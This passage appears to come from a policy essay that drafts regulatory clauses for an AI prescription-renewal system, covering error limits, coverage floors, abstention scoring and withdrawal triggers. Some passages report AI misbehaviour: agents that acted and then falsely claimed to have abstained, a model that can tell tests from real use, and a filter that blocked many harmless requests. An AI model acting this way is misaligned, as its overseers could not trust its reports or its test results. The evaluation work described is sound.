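The following draft covers one such system. Every number in it is illustrative.

| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | The system may renew 40 listed drugs for adults, at an unchanged dose, for up to 90 days. It must pass all other requests to a clinician and count them. |
| Triggers | The system must abstain if a required record is missing, if it finds a listed symptom or drug interaction, or if its confidence score is below 0.95. It may not abstain for any other reason. |
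| Error limit | Before launch, the deployer must show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of approvals are wrong. |
| Severity | The deployer must also show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of approvals contain an error that could cause death, a hospital stay or lasting harm. |
| Coverage floor | The system must approve at least 70% of in-scope requests each month. |
| Subgroups | The deployer must report coverage and errors for each listed patient group, and show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of approvals are wrong in each. |
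| Handoff | A clinician must decide within 24 hours, or within 4 hours if the patient has less than two days' supply. The deployer must tell the patient how long the wait will be and which symptoms need urgent care. |
| Record | For each request, the deployer must log the system version, the score, the trigger, any missing item, the hidden tentative answer, the final decision and the time of each step. |
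| Monitoring | Each month, independent clinicians must judge 300 random approvals and 100 random abstentions without seeing what the system decided. |
| Re-testing | The deployer must repeat the test before it changes the model, the prompt, the threshold or the drug list. |
| Withdrawal | If a monthly sample of approvals contains five errors, or two serious ones, a named official must restore full physician review within 24 hours. |

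With 6,000 checked approvals, the system could pass with at most 47 errors, no more than one of them serious. At 70% coverage, the deployer would need about 8,600 requests to get that many approvals. The limit for subgroups is looser because some groups are small. A group needs 99 error-free approvals to meet a 3% limit, compared with 299 for a 1% limit.

Serious errors need their own limit because an average can hide a few disastrous ones. Weighting errors by harm helps when comparing systems. If a minor error counts as 1 and a serious one as 100, a system with 40 minor errors scores 40, while a system with six minor and four serious errors scores 406. But a weighted total would still let a deployer offset one serious error by avoiding 100 minor ones, so the draft caps serious errors separately. Such grading is practical. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic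 already uses a published medical risk scale to rate cases where its system and clinicians disagree. If the limit is binding, someone independent of the company should assign the grades.

Some clauses resemble Utah's rules, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) has two more worth copying. Doctronic must send the state excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful uses, and before the system handles a patient's request, it must tell the patient how to complain to the state. Complaints can reveal harms too rare to appear in a monthly sample. Healthesystems reports that pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI, so they provide another check.

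### Setting the coverage floor

A coverage floor stops a deployer from meeting the error limit by answering almost nothing. One way to set it is from the number of cases people can review on time. If 1,000 requests arrive each day and clinicians can review 300, coverage below 70% creates a backlog. The floor must also be lower than the share of requests clinicians would approve. If they would approve only 65%, a system could reach 70% coverage only by approving requests it should not.

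The floor should apply to the deployment as a whole, not to individual decisions. A system that had to approve 70% of each day's requests would approve doubtful ones to reach that figure. Under the draft, a deployer whose monthly coverage fell below 70% would have to find the cause. If the deployer could not fix the problem, it would have to seek approval for a narrower scope or withdraw the system. It could not lower the threshold without a new test.

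Together, the floor and the error limit can exclude a system that is accurate enough if the deployer has too few labelled cases to prove it. In the earlier example with a 5% limit, 1,000 labelled cases supported a rule with only 60% coverage. A 70% floor would have excluded that system until the deployer had about 3,000 cases, enough to support 90% coverage. The deployer would have to pay for more labels or run the system under full physician review in the meantime.

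### Where the three views conflict

The cost, guarantee and evidence views would write several clauses differently.

| Clause | Cost view | Guarantee view | Evidence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Approving is likely to do more harm than waiting | The score is below a threshold certified on labelled cases | A required document or approval is missing |
| Errors | Published costs for each kind of error and delay | A limit on the error rate, with a confidence level | An inspectable basis for each approval |
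| Coverage floor | Unnecessary if the cost of waiting is accurate | Essential, because a system can meet any limit by abstaining | Applies only to requests with complete evidence |
| Handoff | Faster review justifies more abstention | No effect on the certified error rate | Goes to whoever can supply what is missing |
| Re-testing | After a change in costs, such as a staff cut | After a change in the model, prompt or patients | After a change in the standard of evidence |

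The evidence view can make the coverage floor impossible to meet. If a system must check a patient's health record before approving a renewal, but cannot reach the records of 40% of patients, its coverage cannot exceed 60%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has considered requiring access to health records. A regulator could accept pharmacy records instead, fund better access or lower the floor. It should make that choice openly, because otherwise the deployer has a reason to treat incomplete records as complete.

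The cost and evidence views conflict when waiting is dangerous. For example, a patient's blood thinner may run out tomorrow while the required blood test is two weeks overdue. The cost view could favour approving a refill, while the evidence view requires the system to abstain. A handoff clause can ease the conflict by sending the case to an on-call clinician, who can authorise a few days' supply until the patient is tested. If nobody is on call, the regulator must decide in advance which view prevails.

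A system with a certified error rate can still approve cases that it should refer under the cost view. Suppose 5,700 of the 6,000 approvals have an error rate of 0.2% and the other 300 have an error rate of 10%. The system makes about 41 errors, or 0.7%, which is within the 1% limit. But if an error costs 100 and a referral costs 5, the system should refer any renewal with a 10% chance of error, because approving it has an expected cost of 10. The regulator could address this by setting a separate limit for the approvals with the lowest scores.

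A workable approach is to check the required evidence first, use published costs to choose the threshold, and then test whether the resulting approvals stay within the error limits. The evidence check needs careful wording. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) shows that a fixed number of confirmations means less as a system consults more sources, so a rule that requires two records to confirm a dose becomes less strict as the system consults more records.

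Suppose a dose has an 80% chance of being current. Each record confirms a current dose 90% of the time and an outdated one 20% of the time, independently of the others. If two of three records confirm the dose, then by Wu's formula, the chance that it is current is 91%. If two of six do, the chance is about 2%, because four records that would probably have confirmed a current dose did not. The clause should therefore also count missing and conflicting confirmations, but only for records that the system checked.

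### Different thresholds for different uses

A regulator could set a stricter threshold for riskier uses. In *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026) tested this idea in a chatbot filter, with a safety threshold of 0.95 for medical requests and 0.70 for creative writing. The filter blocked 2% of harmless medical requests and 3% of harmless creative writing requests, down from 15% and 25% in a version that used 0.6 for all requests.

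The higher thresholds cannot explain this improvement, so something else must have differed between the two versions. The published rule is that the filter abstains when a score is below its threshold, so raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.95 should block at least as many harmless requests. The filter lowers its thresholds for users with a high "trust" score, which may have contributed. Most of the tests concerned safety refusal, so they are weak evidence about abstaining from answers that may be wrong.

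Adjusting the threshold for trust would be hard to defend in a renewal system, because two patients with identical records could get different decisions, and an attacker could behave well for a while to get a lower threshold. The same study shows why a test needs a coverage floor. At its strictest setting, the filter caught every unsafe request, but half of the requests it blocked were harmless. If half the test requests were unsafe, a filter that blocked everything would have produced the same results.

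There is still good reason to vary thresholds, because errors and delays do more harm in some cases than in others. A prescription renewal system could have one threshold for blood thinners and another for skin creams, as long as the deployer fixes both in advance and tests them separately. Wu argues that a threshold set for one field should not be used in another, because it reflects a judgment specific to that field about how bad an error is compared with no answer.

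### Choosing the test cases

A test measures the error rate that patients will face only if its cases resemble theirs. Doctronic's proposal to Utah supported its claim of reliability with a study of 500 urgent-care video or phone visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of visits, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Neither figure is an error rate for renewals, because an urgent-care patient has a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether an old drug is still suitable. To test a system against the draft requirement, an outside body should take every in-scope request over a period, or a random sample of them, from the clinics that will use the system.

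The test must include cases where the evidence is too weak to support an answer. Wu's evaluation did not. The system read records about past business cases and chose the reason for each outcome, or gave none if the evidence was too weak. Of 1,000 labelled cases, only 162 met the conditions for inclusion, and 33 of those were left for the test. The conditions excluded every case whose correct label was "not determinable", so the test could not show whether abstention was useful. Wu acknowledges this and makes no claim about the value of the system's abstentions.

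A hypothetical example shows how much such a filter can hide. Of 100 cases, 80 have a determinable answer and 20 do not. System A answers all 100 and gets 72 of the 80 right. System B answers 72 of the 80, gets 68 of those right, and abstains on the other 28 cases.

| Test set | System A: coverage and selective risk | System B: coverage and selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80 determinable cases | 100%, 10.0% | 90%, 5.6% |
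| All 100 cases | 100%, 28.0% | 72%, 5.6% |

A buyer might accept System A's extra errors on the filtered set in return for four more correct answers, but on the full set those four answers come with 24 more errors.

A representative sample may contain few cases of any one kind of missing evidence, so the test also needs paired cases. In one version of a request, the patient's recent kidney test is on file and the system should approve; in the other, the test is missing and the system should abstain. Testing only the second version would reward needless abstention. Li and Gu's results show this danger. They trained copies of one model on different single problems, and two of the copies abstained correctly on similar shares of unanswerable questions, 82.9% and 80.2%. But the first solved only 80.3% of the answerable questions, compared with 88.2% for the second, and abstained needlessly about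 twice as often.

Pairs also help distinguish restraint from inability. A system that cannot process any renewal will pass every case that calls for abstention. *AgentAbstain* therefore uses a second measure that counts only the pairs in which the agent completed the ordinary task. In those pairs, the median agent still failed to abstain in 41% of the cases that called for it.

Error rate and coverage should be measured on the representative sample. Half of the paired cases call for abstention, which is probably far more than in a clinic, so results on them do not predict what patients will experience. The test designers must keep both versions of each pair out of the training and tuning data. Otherwise, a developer could tune the system on one version and gain an advantage on the other.

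### Scoring abstention as a separate outcome

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes four changes to how public benchmarks report results, and all four suit a regulator's test.

The benchmark should score correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and publish the abstention rate beside accuracy. It should divide the questions into groups, including one for questions that nobody could answer with the information given, and report whether the model's confidence scores are calibrated. Ravikumar argues that these measures work only in combination. For instance, an abstention rate without the new scoring describes a model's behaviour but gives developers no reason to improve it.

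To show the effect of the new scoring, Ravikumar rescored published results from 2024 on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. A correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. An error loses 1 point in one version and 2 in the other, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and about 67%. The scores are per 100 questions.

| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Score if an error loses 1 | Score if an error loses 2 |
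|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always abstains | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |

GPT-4o ranked second of eight models on accuracy but sixth on both penalized scores. With the larger penalty, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first, although it answered only a quarter of the questions. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores across a range of penalties because errors harm some buyers more than others. A regulator overseeing a single use can instead set one penalty. At the draft's threshold of 0.95, an error would lose 19 points.

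The program that always abstains outscores every model in the table. A model can beat it only if the percentage of its answers that are correct exceeds the threshold, and none of these models got above 47%. Ravikumar considers a ranking with such a program at the top logically correct but useless for comparing ability. For a regulator, scoring abstention as zero would be misleading, because patients who wait may be harmed. The score should include a penalty for each delay, and the coverage floor should also apply.

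The results should include calibration because the threshold depends on it. Ravikumar compares a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 95% confidence with one that is right half the time and always reports 50%. Under the draft's threshold, the first would approve every request and get 30% wrong, while the second would approve none. The second is useless for renewals, but this is clear from its scores. Models' calibration can be compared fairly only at the same coverage, because a model that answers only easy questions will usually look better calibrated.

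Ravikumar also calls for reporting abstention by subgroup. A model that abstains more often on medical questions in Swahili may lack knowledge, or it may be too cautious with questions it could answer. To tell these apart, the report should give each group's accuracy on answered questions next to its abstention rate, and compare questions of similar difficulty. The draft requires both figures, but the independent clinicians would also have to grade each request's difficulty.

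Faulty labels can penalise a system for abstaining correctly. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions and 57% of those on virology. A test with that many errors could not verify a 1% error limit. Two clinicians should therefore label each renewal independently, and a third should settle disagreements. Any of them may answer "cannot tell from this record". Ravikumar limits the proposals to tasks with discrete answers, so they fit an approval well but not a long conversation in which a chatbot gives advice.

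For each test, the deployer should publish the number of right answers given, wrong answers given, right answers withheld and wrong answers withheld. In the earlier example, a system that answers 900 of 1,000 cases has counts of 864, 36, 60 and 40. From these, anyone can work out the system's coverage, its selective risk and how many right answers it withholds for each error it avoids. Publishing all four counts also prevents the deployer from disclosing the selective risk without the coverage.

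The deployer should count the withheld answers using the tentative answers in the log, and report the counts separately for each trigger. If the score trigger withholds 50 right answers for each error avoided, the system probably abstains too often. If a missing blood test triggered the abstention, a right tentative answer does not count as over-abstention, because the requirement did not allow the system to approve that case.

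### Using a language model to recognise abstentions

A renewal system can record "approved" or "referred" as a fixed code, so a simple program can count its abstentions. Abstentions in free text are harder to count, because a chatbot may express doubt, give half an answer, or decline and then guess. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether a reply is an abstention, as Kirichenko and colleagues did in AbstentionBench.

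These judges make too many mistakes to certify a strict limit on their own. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge with a human on 100 replies to unanswerable questions. They agreed on 84, and in 10 of the 16 disagreements the judge labelled the reply an abstention and the human did not. The paper describes this bias as acceptable on the grounds that it doesn't consistently favour any one model. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all 100 replies and was also the judge, so the comparison cannot show whether the judge makes the same errors on other models' replies.

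A judge's mistakes affect some systems more than others. Suppose a system truly abstains on a share $a$ of the questions. If the judge recognises a share $s$ of real abstentions and mistakes a share $f$ of answers for abstentions, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

If the judge recognizes 95% of abstentions ($s=0.95$) and mistakes 10% of answers for abstentions ($f=0.10$), a system that abstains on 80% of the questions gets a measured rate of 78%, and one that abstains on 20% gets 27%. These errors make the second, worse system look better and shrink the gap from 60 percentage points to 51. Wrong answers that the judge labels as abstentions also go uncounted in the selective risk. If people check a random sample of the judge's labels for each system, the tester can estimate $s$ and $f$ and solve for the true abstention rate, $a$.

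An agent's text alone can be badly misleading about whether it abstained. *AgentAbstain* checked the log of actions and caught 98 of the 115 runs in which an agent went ahead and then claimed to have abstained. The other 17 runs involved tasks whose only product was a report, so there was no action to find.

A sound procedure takes the outcome from the log where there is one and uses a judge only for text. The judge should come from a different model family and should not know whether abstention was the right response. People should read every reply that could count as a serious error, which will be a small share of the replies even in a system that answers thousands of patients.

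### Authorisation that can be withdrawn

A test result describes one system in one setting at one time. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that permission to deploy AI should be just as specific. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a managerial problem that was beyond the AI's ability. A regulator that approved the AI for "consulting" would have approved it for that problem too. By the same reasoning, permission for an AI to renew prescriptions for blood pressure tablets should not extend to starting a patient on a new drug.

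Konrad and colleagues argue that regulators can allow a model's use without understanding its inner workings. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, because they rely on examinations, supervision, liability and the power to remove a licence. They ask for equivalent controls on AI. Each deployment should have a defined scope, outputs that others can check, monitoring, a named accountable party, a way for people to challenge decisions and a procedure for withdrawing permission. If any of these is missing, the regulator should withhold permission, however strong the others are.

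Monitoring is the weak point in medicine. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 FDA-approved AI devices, of which only 62 had documents describing a prospective study of performance after launch. Their own scheme records only whether each control is present and sufficiently documented, so a deployer might pass with a documented plan to withdraw the system at a 20% error rate. The regulator still has to set such thresholds.

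Konrad and colleagues want the thresholds and incidents that trigger withdrawal to be set in advance, with a named decision-maker and a deadline for action. Utah's agreement with Doctronic meets part of this standard. Either side can end it at any time, and it becomes void if the company breaks its obligations and cannot offer an adequate plan to fix the problem. But the termination clause does not specify any error rate or incident that would oblige the state to act. The state declined a request from its medical licensing board for a suspension. The board also objected that nobody had consulted it beforehand, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*. A clause that named the decision-maker and the evidence required would have shown the board and the state what could change the decision, though it would not have prevented their disagreement.

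An automatic trigger has to allow for chance variation. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a monthly sample of 300 approvals will contain five or more errors about 2% of the time, so a sound system would set off a false alarm in roughly one year out of five. If the true rate rises to 2%, twice the limit, the trigger has about a 72% chance of firing in any given month. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

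Sudden withdrawal can also harm patients, because clinicians who normally review 300 requests a day would face 1,000. The draft therefore returns the system to full physician review, where it still helps with paperwork but cannot approve renewals alone. The deployer should arrange the extra staff before launch.

### Gaming the requirement

The clauses rule out many ways a deployer could pass without offering a safe and useful service, but most leave some loopholes.

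| Way of gaming the requirement | What limits it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Answering only the easiest requests | Coverage floor and fixed scope | Discouraging difficult patients from applying |
| Using "uncertainty" to avoid some patients | Listed triggers, subgroup reports and checks on the scores | Requiring records that some patients cannot obtain |
| Repeating the test until the system passes | Registration of every attempt, and a correction for their number | Private practice on similar cases |
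| Memorising the test | Secret cases that outsiders replace regularly | Training for the style of the test |
| Labelling serious errors as minor | Independent grading without knowledge of the system's decision | Disputes over what counts as serious |
| Passing blame to rushed reviewers | Deadlines and error rates for handed-off cases | Meeting the deadline with hasty reviews |
| Changing the system after approval | Version logs and mandatory re-testing | Changes by an outside model supplier that the deployer does not notice |

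The regulator would have to add a register of test attempts to the draft, along with error rates for the cases that clinicians take over. Replacing secret test cases need not be expensive. AgentAbstain includes a program that generates new paired tasks, and three reviewers each judged 94 to 98 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed. Clinicians would also need to review medical cases.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A system could therefore be less careful in the clinic than in the test without anyone intending it. The monthly samples reduce this risk because they use ordinary requests that clinicians judge afterwards, so the requests contain no sign that anyone will check the answers.

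Discouraging patients before they apply is harder to detect. A deployer could advertise only to young people, offer the service in only one language or ask so many questions that patients with complicated histories give up. The coverage figure would not include patients lost in these ways. The regulator could count people who start a request but do not finish it, and compare the system's users with everyone in the area who takes the listed drugs. It would still have to find out whether the missing patients had gone to a doctor or stopped taking their medicine.
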